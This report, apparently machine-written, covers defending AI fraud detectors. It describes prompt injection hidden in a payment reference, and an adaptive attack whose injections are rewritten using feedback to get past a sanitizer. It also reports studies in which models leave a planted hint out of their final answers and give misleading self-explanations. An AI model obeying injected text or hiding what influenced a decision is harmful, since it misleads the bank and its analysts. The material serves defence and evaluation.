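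Zeng and colleagues also tested a cruder check in *FraudBench*, called *clipping*, which moves any value more than three standard deviations from the average to that limit. They found it unreliable as a defence. For example, the earlier two-field detector holds transfers of €5,250 or more at noon. With clipping, it would treat every amount above €3,000 as €3,000, so the score at noon could never exceed 1.75 and the thief could send any amount without being held. A bank should hold a record with an extreme value and leave the value unchanged.

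The bank's template already fixes the order of a payment's fields, but that order may make the model less accurate than another would. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tried 15 column orders on each of its datasets. The median gap between the best and worst accuracy was 2.67 percentage points for TabPFN and 1.54 for the second version of TabICL, and the largest gap was about eight points. *Robustness is Important* reports that column order has little or no effect on conventional tabular models.

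Language models aren't always sensitive to column order. In *Enhancing Tabular Learners with Context-Aware Semantic Embeddings* (2026), classifiers using a language model's embeddings averaged 81.0% accuracy across five column orders, with a variation of only 0.2 points. That average could still hide changes in individual decisions.

The bank could also average the scores from several orderings, as AnoLLM does. With five orderings, Gemma 3-12B would take about seven seconds per payment instead of 1.4. For invoices, the bank could sort the lines by a fixed rule, though this would discard any information in the original order.

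### Separating outside text from instructions

The payment reference still contains an instruction to give a low score. The simplest defence is to put special characters around outside text and tell the model that everything between them is data. Another is to repeat the real task after the outside text, and a third is to use a small classifier to detect injected instructions.

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compared these defences with a *sanitizer*. This is a separate call to a language model, which receives the user's task and the outside text and removes any instructions unrelated to the task from the text. The table shows GPT-4o's results on the banking tasks in their corrected version of the AgentDojo benchmark.

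| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 86.6% | 87.5% |
| Special characters around outside text | 24.3% | 86.3% | 83.3% |
| Task repeated after outside text | 19.9% | 90.3% | 93.8% |
| Injection classifier | 6.5% | 35.7% | 41.7% |
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 81.5% | 70.8% |

The classifier stopped most attacks but made the assistant almost useless. The sanitizer was a much better compromise. How much it reduced task completion is uncertain, because results without an attack varied by about seven points between runs.

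On another test, Agent Security Bench, the sanitizer cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 67.5% to 16.3%. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 68.8% to 63.4%. With special characters around the text, the attack success rate was slightly higher than with no defense, at 73.6%.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that such benchmarks are too weak to prove a defence works. Agent Security Bench gives the agent the attacker's tools even when the agent didn't select them, then counts any use of those tools as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools, 9.3% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 2.6% with the sanitizer. Many attacks in these benchmarks are also easy to recognise because they use fixed phrases or conspicuous tags.

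They therefore built a stronger attack in three stages. It first tries standard injections, then instructions disguised as routine information about the document. If these fail, a language model rewrites the attack up to ten times, using information about the defence and feedback on earlier attempts. On AgentDojo's workplace chat tasks, the sanitizer stopped every standard injection, but 30% of attacks succeeded by the end of the third stage. The "perfect security" claimed in the paper's abstract therefore holds only against weaker attacks, and not even against those on Agent Security Bench.

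A sanitizer can also remove evidence that a fraud detector needs, because an attempt to influence the detector is a strong sign of fraud. An assistant that pays bills can work from the cleaned text alone, but for fraud detection the bank should keep the original reference and hold any payment from which the sanitizer removes an instruction to the model. The sanitizer should run only on free text, so that it can't change an amount.

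This would stop the altered transfer if the sanitizer detected the instruction. A false reference with no instruction, such as "roof repair" alone, would still get through.

### Marking evidence and looking for attacks

*FraudShield* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) keeps suspicious wording in the text and labels it. A language model first looks for words associated with four tactics: urgency, suspicious details such as odd web addresses, requests for sensitive information, and claims of authority. It rates its confidence in each match from 0 to 10, and the system discards matches below 5. The system then tags the remaining matches and gives the tagged text, along with reasons for suspicion, to the model that has to respond.

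On a benchmark of scam messages, this raised the share that GPT-4o-mini recognised and refused from 70.7% to 93.0%. For fake job adverts, the share rose from 4% to 76%. A general instruction to respond safely lowered the overall share to 56.5%.

The benchmark contains only fraudulent cases, so it can't measure false alarms. To check whether the method harms ordinary use, Xu and colleagues tested it on multiple-choice questions about academic and professional subjects, and accuracy did not change. That test can't show how often the method would flag an honest but urgent invoice. The method also has little to mark in the words "roof repair".

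A bank might instead tell the model to look out for attacks, but this can make its judgement worse. In *Conversations Risk Detection LLMs in Financial Agents via Multi-Stage Generative Rollout*, Jiang and Wu (2026) asked OpenAI's o3 model to identify unsafe conversations with financial agents. When they added adversarial reasoning to the prompt, the average F1 over two types of risk fell from 83.3% to 82.9%. For one type, the reported share of safe conversations that the model correctly passed fell from 95% to 33%.

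The actual fall was probably much smaller. The 95% fits a set with 81 safe conversations, while the 33% fits a set with three, so the paper appears to swap the two types of risk between rows. Once the sets are matched by size, the figures imply that errors rose from 9 to 14 in 121 conversations, because the new prompt caught two more unsafe conversations but raised seven more false alarms.

Jiang and Wu's full system, FinSec, moves the adversarial reasoning into a separate layer. Other layers match known patterns of suspicious behaviour and judge the meaning of the conversation, and the system combines their scores. Its F1 of 90.1% is consistent with six errors in the same 121 conversations, which would be only three fewer than with the original prompt. This is some evidence for separating adversarial reasoning from the other checks, but the data includes no payment records.

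### Adding a second model

The cleaned transfer goes to the language model and to a separate tabular model that never receives the reference. If the sanitizer misses the instruction in the reference, the tabular model is therefore unaffected. However, both models receive the new time, so moving the transfer to noon may lower both scores. Attacks that fool one model also often fool others trained on similar data, so using two different algorithms may add little protection if they rely on the same fields.

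Suppose each model at the hypothetical bank catches 80% of the 1,000 frauds and flags 1% of the 999,000 honest payments. Suppose also that the models' mistakes on honest payments are independent. The table compares two possibilities for the frauds.

| Models that flag the payment | Frauds, if misses are independent | Frauds, if both miss the same ones | Honest payments | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
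| Both | 640 | 800 | 100 | Hold |
| Only one | 320 | 0 | 19,780 | Send to a person |
| Neither | 40 | 200 | 979,120 | Release |

If two models each miss 200 of 1,000 frauds and their misses are independent, only 40 frauds get past both. But if the same frauds fool both models, the second one catches nothing extra. The bank should therefore test each disguise on both models at once, because separate attack success rates don't measure how often both fail.

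Averaging the scores from several models can hide the effect of a manipulated input. The ensemble in *FraudBench* averages the fraud probabilities from three tabular models. If a bank averaged a language model's estimate with a tabular model's in the same way, an injected instruction might cut the language model's estimate to 5% while the tabular model's stayed at 90%. The average would be 47.5%, and a bank with a 50% threshold would release the transfer. The bank would avoid this mistake if it reviewed transfers on which the models disagreed this much.

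Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* that combining three kinds of warning signal worked better than using any one of them, sometimes substantially. They tested language tasks outside finance, so their results don't show whether a fraudster's edit would fool both a language model and a tabular model.

### Delay and cost

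Tabular models are much faster than language models. Yu and Guo (2026), in *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security*, measured 4.6 milliseconds per decision for XGBoost on one CPU thread and about 43 milliseconds for detectors based on Qwen3-4B on a graphics processor. The study tested both on detecting attacks on AI agents in simulated sessions, such as reading a private file and then emailing it to an outsider, rather than on detecting payment fraud.

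XGBoost also had a higher F1, 0.76 against 0.71 for the best language-model detector, but it had an advantage because its input fields included direct measures of the patterns in the simulated attacks. The 43 milliseconds covers only computing the embeddings. A model that writes an answer takes longer (Gemma 3-12B took 1.4 seconds per payment), and a sanitizer adds another call.

A language model that takes 1.4 seconds per payment would need 389 hours to score a million payments one at a time. A bank could run the tabular model first and use the language model only for the most suspicious 2%, which would take under eight hours. But if a thief fooled the tabular model, the language model would never check the payment, so the bank would lose much of the benefit of having two models. It could recover some of that benefit by running the language model overnight on a random sample of released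 payments, though the bank might discover a fraud only after the money had gone.

Another option is to use the language model only before scoring begins. In *Patching the Blind Spots*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave language models a summary of how an existing tree model detects fraud on an e-commerce platform. The language models wrote readable rules for detecting fraud that the tree model might miss. Each rule had to focus on a field that the tree model underweighted. The researchers kept the rules that past cases supported and used them to adjust the tree model's scores.

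At the same precision, the rules raised recall by 2.26 percentage points. Results varied between the three language models, from a loss of 0.28 points to a gain of 3.88, so Qu and colleagues averaged the scores from all three sets of rules. On a public dataset of bank account applications, recall hardly changed. This design adds no language-model delay to payments and, like the code-writing method described earlier, isn't exposed to prompt injection through records. But the gains were measured on past fraud, so they don't show how well the rules would work once fraudsters adapted to them.

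### Sending disagreements to a person

Yu and Guo's framework uses two thresholds instead of one, so it can allow low-risk actions, block high-risk ones and restrict those in between, for example by asking for confirmation. A bank could put transactions its models disagree on in the middle category. Suppose the language model passes the noon transfer, but the tabular model flags it because a large sum is going to a new payee. The bank would then hold the transfer while an investigator reviews it.

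The investigator needs evidence that the thief didn't supply, so rereading "roof repair" would add nothing. Calling the customer on a number the bank held before the login was stolen could settle the matter.

Highlighting text in scam messages may help people recognise them. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues with 200 people, 97% of those who saw FraudShield's highlights recognised a scam, compared with 76% of those who saw the same text without them. The participants saw fraudulent texts, so the experiment doesn't rule out that highlights might also make people suspicious of honest ones.

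If the two models at the hypothetical bank made independent errors, they would disagree on about 20,100 payments per million. Reviewing these at five minutes each would take 1,675 hours, and only 1.6% of them would be fraud. The bank would probably have to limit review to larger payments or use stricter thresholds. A thief who knew the minimum amount for review could stay below it, so the bank should also review a random sample of the smaller payments on which the models disagree.

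### Limiting what a refusal reveals

If the bank holds the transfer, its message should not include the score, the words that raised suspicion or the check that caught it, because an attacker could use these details to rewrite the input. In the third stage of Bhagwatkar and colleagues' attack, repeated rewriting with feedback added 17.5 percentage points to the attack success rate against the sanitizer. The attacker also knew how the defence worked, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the feedback.

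Response time can reveal the same information. If a validation error appears at once but a hold by the language model takes more than a second, the thief can tell how far the transfer got. The bank can prevent this by sending every refusal after the same delay, with the same wording.

The bank can't hide from the thief whether the money arrived, so it also has to limit attempts. Suppose each new version of the transfer has an independent 10% chance of passing. Three attempts give the thief a 27% chance of at least one success. With 50 stolen logins and three attempts on each, success is almost certain. The bank should also count failed attempts by device and receiving account. This would force the thief to keep finding new accounts, and domestic ones cost €700 each in the threat model.

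## Measuring robustness before and after deployment

Defences that work separately may fail together, so the bank has to measure how much fraud the whole detector catches once fraudsters adapt to it. This requires three sets of records: training data, validation data for choosing settings, and test data held back until the end. The test has six steps.

1. Split the records by date, and keep each customer or company in only one set.
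2. Choose the threshold on unaltered validation data, then leave it fixed.
3. Run the detector on the test frauds and attack only those it catches.
4. Reject any edit that falls outside the threat model.
5. Let the attacker study the defences and adapt to them.
6. Report robust recall, queries, the cost of the edits and false alerts, with confidence intervals.

### Splitting the records

If a company misstated its accounts five years running, a random split might put four of those years in the training data and the fifth in the test set. A model could then classify the fifth year correctly by recognising the company, without learning anything about fraud. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends splitting at the highest practical level that keeps related records together, such as the customer, supplier or issuer. It also recommends reporting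 results separately for unfamiliar institutions or document templates and for later periods.

Splitting data by account doesn't always keep the test patterns out of training. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) randomly divided 1,000 trading accounts between training and test sets, without keeping together accounts that had joined the same pump-and-dump scheme, in which traders push up a price and then sell. Accounts from one scheme could therefore land in both sets, so the model may already have learned the coordination patterns it was tested on, although the paper describes them as new to the model. Splitting by scheme would have tested that claim better.

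Random splits over time also leak information. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026), AI agents built financial prediction models and estimated the models' scores. In 28 runs, the agents checked their models on randomly chosen periods, and 26 of the resulting estimates were more than 0.2 too high. Neighbouring periods had nearly identical inputs and overlapping 20-day outcomes. When the instructions required a gap between the periods, no estimate was more than 0.049 too high. A fraud campaign that lasts several weeks could cause the same problem in payment data.

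A test should also record when each label became known. *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025) reports delays of up to 16 years between a company's fraud and the regulator's announcement, and treats a "not fraud" label as reliable only after eight years. If a test imitates a detector built in 2020, the training data must label a 2018 fraud that came to light in 2023 as "not fraud", because nobody knew about it in 2020. But the test labels should use everything known today.

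No data split can remove what a language model learned before the bank obtained it. *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?* (2026) masked transcripts of calls between managers and investors, then tested whether models could predict which companies would later correct their accounts. A language model with 27 billion parameters reached an AUC of 0.665. It could also name the company for 66% of the masked transcripts, so it may have recalled whether the company later corrected its accounts.

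A "not fraud" label is reliable only for company filings at least eight years old, but a model from 2026 has probably read about those companies. One option is to measure recall only on frauds announced after the model's training data ends, and to measure false alarms separately on older filings. The measured false-alarm rate might still be lower than the true rate, because the model may remember which companies were never found to have committed fraud.

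### Choosing the threshold by cost

Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, c_FP the cost of flagging an honest payment and c_FN the cost of passing a fraud. Flagging the payment costs (1 − p) × c_FP on average, and passing it costs p × c_FN. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN,

which rearranges to

p > c_FP ÷ (c_FP + c_FN).

If a false alert costs €20 and a missed fraud costs €2,000, the bank should flag any payment whose probability of fraud is above 20 ÷ 2,020, or about 1%. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) mistakenly puts the cost of a missed fraud in the numerator, which would raise the threshold to about 99%. The paper's practical method avoids this mistake by calculating the total cost at many thresholds and choosing the threshold with the lowest cost.

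The cost of a missed fraud depends on the amount, so the alert threshold should too. If a false alert costs €20, the bank should flag a €4,800 transfer when the probability of fraud exceeds 0.4%, but a €50 payment only when it exceeds 29%. A thief could exploit this by sending 96 payments of €50 instead of one transfer of €4,800, so the bank should base the cost on the total recently sent to the same payee.

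The rule also needs probabilities that match real fraud rates. The bank can convert a language model's scores from 1 to 5 into probabilities by counting how often payments with each score turned out to be fraud in the validation data. If 0.3% of payments with a score of 2 are fraud and 1.5% of those with a score of 3 are, then under this rule the bank should hold payments that score 3 or higher.

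Those counts will mislead if the validation data contains too few honest payments. To save computation, *LLM-Enhanced Heterogeneous Graph Learning with Business Semantics for Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) kept all 1,105 frauds in one validation set but only 1,105 of its 184,135 honest payments. It then gave each of those honest payments a weight of about 167 when calculating ranking measures. Precision needs the same correction, because a detector that caught 80% of the frauds and flagged 1% of the honest payments would have a precision of 99% on the reduced set but only 32% on the full one. *FinFraudBench* (2026) also publishes results on balanced subsets, although frauds make up only 0.39% and 0.15% of its two full test sets.

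### From robust recall to missed fraud

Suppose the detector catches 800 of 1,000 test frauds, and the attacker finds a feasible disguise for 600 of those 800. The attack success rate is 600 ÷ 800, or 75%, and robust recall is 200 ÷ 1,000, or 20%. The 200 frauds the detector originally missed need no disguise, but they still count in the denominator of robust recall. The attacker leaves honest payments unaltered. The counts of changed predictions in *FraudBench*, by Zeng and colleagues, don't follow this rule. They can include honest records that the model newly flagged, which doesn't help a fraudster.

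The test should also resubmit each caught fraud unchanged, as a control. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* includes this control, and it matters more for language models because their answers can vary between identical requests. If a model catches a particular fraud 95% of the time, a thief who submits it up to three times has a 14% chance of getting it through without disguising it. Without the control, the tester would wrongly attribute such successes to the disguise.

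Robust recall is calculated as if every fraudster found the best disguise. Suppose instead that fraudsters adapt only 400 of 1,000 frauds, and that the detector catches 80% of ordinary frauds and 20% of adapted ones. It then catches 480 of the 600 ordinary frauds and 80 of the 400 adapted ones, so overall recall is 56%. The bank misses 440 frauds, compared with 200 if no fraudsters adapted. The 40% share of adapted frauds is a guess about behaviour, so the bank should publish the 80% and 20% figures next to any forecast that uses it.

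Lowering the threshold catches some of the missed fraud but produces more false alerts. The table uses invented detection rates for one million payments and the costs given above. The second row shows the current setting.

| Honest payments flagged | False alerts | Frauds missed, nobody adapts | Frauds missed, 40% adapt | Total cost, nobody adapts | Total cost, 40% adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
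| 0.5% | 4,995 | 280 | 528 | €660,000 | €1,156,000 |
| 1% | 9,990 | 200 | 440 | €600,000 | €1,080,000 |
| 2% | 19,980 | 140 | 324 | €680,000 | €1,048,000 |
| 4% | 39,960 | 100 | 240 | €999,000 | €1,279,000 |

If no fraudsters adapt, moving from the second row to the third catches 60 more frauds and adds 9,990 false alerts. Only 0.6% of the extra alerts are frauds, which is below the 1% needed to justify them. If 40% of fraudsters adapt, the same move catches 116 more frauds, or 1.1% of the extra alerts, which is just enough to justify it.

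Even with four times as many false alerts, the bank would miss more frauds than it did before fraudsters adapted. The table also assumes that fraudsters keep the same disguises when the threshold changes. The tester should use manipulated validation data to search for new disguises at each threshold, and save the test data for the threshold the bank chooses.

### Attacks that are too weak

A detector can pass a robustness test because the attack was weak. Gradient attacks fail on tree models, and they can also fail against a defence that rounds its inputs or adds random noise. Such a defence hides the gradient without making the model any harder to fool.

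In *FraudBench*, XGBoost kept an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.774 on the European card payments under Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help the attack. Under HopSkipJump, the figure fell to 0.002, so a test using only Square Attack would have made the model look robust. HopSkipJump starts from a record that already gets the wrong decision and moves it towards the original, using only the detector's decisions. It has no built-in limit on how far the final record can be from the original, so larger edits may explain part of the gap. The two attacks did similar damage on the two other datasets where both were run.

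If a larger attack budget helps the defender, or random search beats an attack with full access to the model, the attack is probably broken. In *Foe for Fraud*, recall stopped falling as the permitted changes grew, which is a similar warning sign.

Discarding invalid records only after the attack can make a model look safe, as it did with the Lending Club loans, and can reverse a comparison between models. On the IEEE-CIS payments, a small neural network withstood the unrestricted Square Attack better than XGBoost did, but XGBoost did better once Zeng and colleagues removed the invalid records. Neither ranking shows which model is safer, because Square Attack did not search for valid records.

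A fixed set of attacks is also too easy a test. The tester should attack the sanitizer, the tabular model, the language model and the fixed rules together, using what the threat model assumes an attacker knows. The test can also allow larger changes to the inputs than training did. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* trained its defences on changes of up to 0.3 and attacked them with changes of up to 0.5.

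The results of several attacks need to be combined fraud by fraud. If one attack gets 400 of the 800 frauds the detector had caught past it, and another gets the other 400 through, the average success rate is 50%, but a thief who could try both attacks would succeed with all 800.

### Reporting the result

A report on the invented test might contain these figures.

| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
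|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recall | 80% | 77–82% |
| Robust recall | 20% | 18–23% |
| Attack success rate on caught frauds | 75% | 72–78% |
| Average attempts on the detector per successful disguise | 1.8 | 1.7–1.9 |
| Median cost of a successful disguise | €400 | €350–€460 |
| Honest payments flagged | 1.00% | 0.98–1.02% |

The intervals treat each fraud as independent. If the 1,000 frauds came from 50 gangs, and each gang's 20 frauds were all caught or all missed, the interval for robust recall would widen to about 11–33%. A bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random redraws of the test data, can allow for this if each redraw takes whole gangs instead of single frauds. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) similarly redraws whole documents for financial question answering, where 1,138 questions concern only 278 documents.

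Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty even when the score is perfect. *FinVerBench* (2026), which tests whether language models can find errors in financial statements, has only 43 statements without errors. If a model raises no false alarms on them, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 8.2%. A bank would need about 3,800 honest payments without a false alarm to show that its model's rate was below 0.1%. The trade surveillance study had 40 suspicious accounts in its test, so catching one more would raise recall by 2.5 percentage points. *FraudBench* took a 10% sample of the European card payments and tested on a fifth of it, which leaves about ten frauds per run.

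The bank should therefore decide in advance which end of the interval must meet its target. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* gives an invented example in which the system with the better overall score fails because the upper end of its interval for serious errors exceeds the limit. A bank that required robust recall of at least 20% would reject the detector in the table, since the true figure could be 18%.

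Money lost is a useful extra measure if it counts the frauds that get through. Baviskar reports that small input changes raised a credit portfolio's expected loss by about 5%. Expected loss is the probability of default times the amount at risk times the share the lender would lose. That probability is probably the model's own estimate. If so, a borrower who hid a bad record from the model would lower the expected loss, and the 5% rise would come mostly from good borrowers whom the attack made look risky.

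### Watching the live detector

After deployment, the bank learns late about the frauds its detector missed, which can make an attack look harmless. For example, if investigators confirm caught frauds at once but customers report only a quarter of the missed ones within 30 days, a detection rate calculated at day 30 leaves out three quarters of the missed frauds and is therefore too high.

| | Caught | Missed | Missed and reported within 30 days | Apparent recall | True recall |
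|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fraudsters adapt | 800 | 200 | 50 | 94% | 80% |
| After 40% adapt | 560 | 440 | 110 | 84% | 56% |

A manager who saw 84% might think the detector was doing better than in its original test. The bank should compare each month's payments at the same ages, such as 30 and 90 days, so that the fall from 94% to 84% is visible.

Reviewing a random sample of passed payments can uncover frauds that nobody reports, but the sample has to be large. With 440 frauds among 989,450 passed payments, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 36% chance of including at least one. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold works better. Suppose the 50,000 highest-scoring passed payments contain 300 of the missed frauds. If the bank reviewed a random 2,000 of them, or one in 25, it would find about 12 frauds. Multiplying by 25 gives an estimate of 300, with a range of roughly 150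 to 520.

The best-disguised frauds score far below the threshold, where the bank learns very little from the review. If the bank checked 1,000 of the other 939,450 payments and found them all honest, there could still be as many as 3,600 frauds among the 939,450. The bank can also send disguised test payments, whose true labels it knows, between accounts it controls. It must keep these out of its training data and case store, where they would count as safe payments.

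Repeated attempts may reveal an attack while the fraudster is still learning. A bank that linked the attempts would easily notice FRAUD-RLA's many early failures against the random forest. The bank can search for held payments that soon reappear with a slightly different amount, time or reference, especially when they share a device or payee. An unusual cluster of payments just below the threshold is another sign. Honest customers also retry blocked payments, so these patterns should prompt a review rather than an automatic block.

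Baviskar suggests that changes in a model's explanations can give an earlier warning than a fall in AUC. However, monitoring the deployed model won't reveal manipulated inputs that a fraudster tests only on a surrogate model. Other fraudsters might deliberately trigger warnings to distract investigators. Zeng and colleagues' survey of attacks on financial AI lists the robustness of monitoring signals as an open problem.

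The bank should repeat the whole test whenever it changes the model, prompt, serialization template, case store or sanitizer. A supplier may also update a hosted model, so the bank should use a fixed version where it can. The bank should run the old and new versions on the same frauds and compare the results case by case, because overall scores can hide new weaknesses. If a new prompt catches 60 frauds that the old one missed but misses 60 that the old one caught, recall stays the same even though thieves could exploit the new misses.

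Manipulated inputs saved from earlier tests can reveal old weaknesses that have returned. They can't show that the new version of the model is safe, because the attacker designed them to fool the old one, so each retest also needs a new search for inputs that fool the new version.

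## Testing whether an explanation reflects the detector's decision

When the detector holds a payment, an analyst has to decide whether the hold was right. An explanation can speed up that decision, but it will mislead the analyst if it gives a reason that had no effect on the score. For the €4,800 transfer, the analyst might receive any of four kinds of explanation.

| Kind | Example | How it can mislead |
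|---|---|---|
| Attribution: a number for each field | The amount added 22 percentage points to the probability of fraud, and the hour added 17 | The numbers depend on which other payments the method uses for comparison |
| Rationale: a reason in words | "Large night-time payment to a new payee" | The model may have relied on something else |
| Cited evidence: records that support the reason | The account history, which shows no earlier payment to this payee | The record may be genuine but have had no effect on the score |
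| Counterfactual: a change that would have reversed the decision | The bank would have released the transfer at noon | Nobody may have run the changed payment through the detector |

An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what drove the decision. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) contrasts this with plausibility, since an explanation can be fluent and persuasive without reflecting what influenced the output. Faithfulness is also separate from whether the detector is right about fraud. The detector may flag fraud correctly but give an unfaithful explanation, or it may faithfully report a poor reason for its decision.

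### Dividing a score among the fields

Attributions often use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The share of field j is

φⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where n is the number of fields and S runs over every set of fields that leaves out j. The term v(S) is the detector's average output when the fields in S keep their values from this payment and the rest take values from other payments. The formula adds the fields one at a time, measures how much the output changes when j joins, and averages that change over every possible order.

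Suppose a detector uses only the amount and the hour, and gives these probabilities of fraud.

| Fields that keep the transfer's values | Average probability of fraud |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1% |
| Amount only | 10% |
| Hour only | 5% |
| Both | 40% |

The amount adds 9 percentage points if it is added first and 35 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 22. The hour adds 4 or 30, so its value is 17. The two values add up to 39, the whole rise from 1% to 40%.

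If the amount stays fixed and the hour is drawn from other payments, the probability falls from 40% to an average of 10%. An analyst could easily misread the 17 as meaning that it would fall only to 23%. The payment looks suspicious mostly because it combines a large amount with a late hour, and the Shapley value splits the effect of that combination equally between the two fields.

Even SHAP's approximations of these values are slow to calculate for a language model. An efficient version in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) needs about 440 model calls to explain one loan with 21 fields. At Gemma 3-12B's 1.4 seconds per call, that would take about ten minutes. A bank could do this for a disputed payment but not for all 10,790 alerts in the earlier example.

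### Rationales that leave out the real influence

A language model writes a rationale the way it writes any other text, by predicting words. If it gives the score first, the rationale can't have caused the score. The card-fraud models trained by Lin and colleagues write the rationale first, so it can affect the answer, though it isn't guaranteed to. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that models have no access to the internal processes behind their outputs, and that asking for an explanation may change the decision.

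*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) tests an explanation by changing something in the input, then checking whether the decision changed and whether the new explanation mentions the change. The explanation should mention the change if, and only if, that change affected the decision.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Young added hints, such as a user's suggested answer, to 498 multiple-choice exam questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. The working acknowledged the hint in 40% to 90% of those cases, depending on the model. When the hint was a user's opinion, the average acknowledgment rate was 54%.

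By a keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their working but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the admission, although the answers may also omit it because they are shorter. Either way, a bank that stored only the final rationale would lose much of the evidence. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

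These were exam questions, but a payment reference that reads "already approved by compliance" could act as a similar hint. The model might lower its score because of the reference and then explain the score by citing the customer's long history with the bank.

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) compared models' stated reasons with SHAP values on financial data. Four small open models predicted company bankruptcy, loan repayment and the expiry of financial licences. Each model also predicted whether each numerical field would have a positive, neutral or negative effect on its prediction. These answers matched the SHAP results for 25% to 57% of fields, depending on the model and the prompt. Random guessing would match about a third.

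This is weaker evidence of unfaithful rationales than it seems. The prompt gave the model only a field's name, with no company or loan to assess, so its answers stated general beliefs rather than explaining a decision. The models also predicted poorly, and two of the four ranked licence expiries worse than chance. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that words such as "profit" in the field names shaped the answers, and suggest replacing the names with neutral codes to check.

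Better evidence for rationales comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mostly on tables about health, income and business. A second model saw one decision and tried to predict what the first would decide in a similar case, with and without the first model's explanation. The explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the wrong predictions. They also helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests a model has some knowledge of its own behaviour.

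But 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models into getting the next case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 justified letting a car continue straight on the principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to have the car swerve when the pedestrians' genders were swapped.

Young's results are compatible with those of Mayne and colleagues, because rationales can be useful on average in ordinary cases and still omit an influence that somebody planted. A fraud analyst needs rationales that work in both situations, and the planted case is harder.

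### Counterfactuals that models write themselves

A bank can check a counterfactual more directly than a rationale, by running the changed record through the detector. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models this way. The models predicted income, house prices and heart disease from records with two to four fields, and each had to propose a change that would reverse its own prediction.

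When the prompt set no limit on the size of the change, nearly all the proposals reversed the prediction, but most of the changes were far too large. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. For the €4,800 transfer, an equivalent explanation would be that the bank would have released €1 sent at noon to the customer's own savings account, which is true but gives the analyst almost no useful information. When the prompt asked for the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, the share of income proposals that did so fell from 97% to 36%.

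Larger models may do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) found that each doubling of model size raised the share of successful reversals by about 12 percentage points on two text tasks. Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between model ability and success, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, while Kalyvas and colleagues started at one billion. The improvement may level off well before models reach frontier size.

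Kalyvas and colleagues also found that when they told models to identify the key reasons before editing the text, the edits matched human reasons more closely but reversed the models' decisions less often. The prompt therefore made the explanations less faithful, but an analyst who judged them by how sensible they sounded would prefer them.

### A triage system that must cite its evidence

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* describes a system that recommends whether a bank should dismiss, monitor or escalate each money-laundering alert. The system combines rationales, cited evidence and counterfactuals.

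The system first retrieves a small set of evidence from the bank's policies, the customer's profile, the rule that triggered the alert, the transactions, and similar past cases. Filters remove records from the wrong customer or period and anything the user isn't allowed to see. A search then ranks the rest by relevance, with a quota for each source so that none crowds out the others. Every item has an identifier.

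The language model writes its recommendation and reasons, citing at least one identifier in every paragraph. It must also list evidence that contradicts the recommendation or is missing. A program then checks that the cited items exist and that the amounts and dates in the text match them. If either check fails, the model gets a description of the error and tries again.

Finally, the system tests the model's stated reasons. It slightly changes a fact the model named as important, such as the other party's risk rating, and checks whether the outcome changes. It also removes a cited item and checks whether the model stops citing it and adjusts its reasoning.

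The data came mainly from a synthetic set of 20,000 alerts and more than 16 million transactions, generated from a statistical model of records at the Danish bank Spar Nord. A simulator called AMLSim supplied further transactions with known laundering patterns. The earliest 70% of alerts formed the training set, the next 10% the validation set and the last 20% the test set. The table shows how well each method identified the alerts that deserved escalation.

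| Method | PR-AUC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Tree model on alert summaries | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Neural network on the account network | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Language model alone | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Full system with counterfactual checks | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

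The next table compares the explanations from the three versions that use a language model.

| Measure | Model alone | With retrieved evidence | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations that refer to a real item | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Sentences whose cited item contains the stated facts | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| Alerts with a small change that reverses the outcome | 28% | 41% | 58% |
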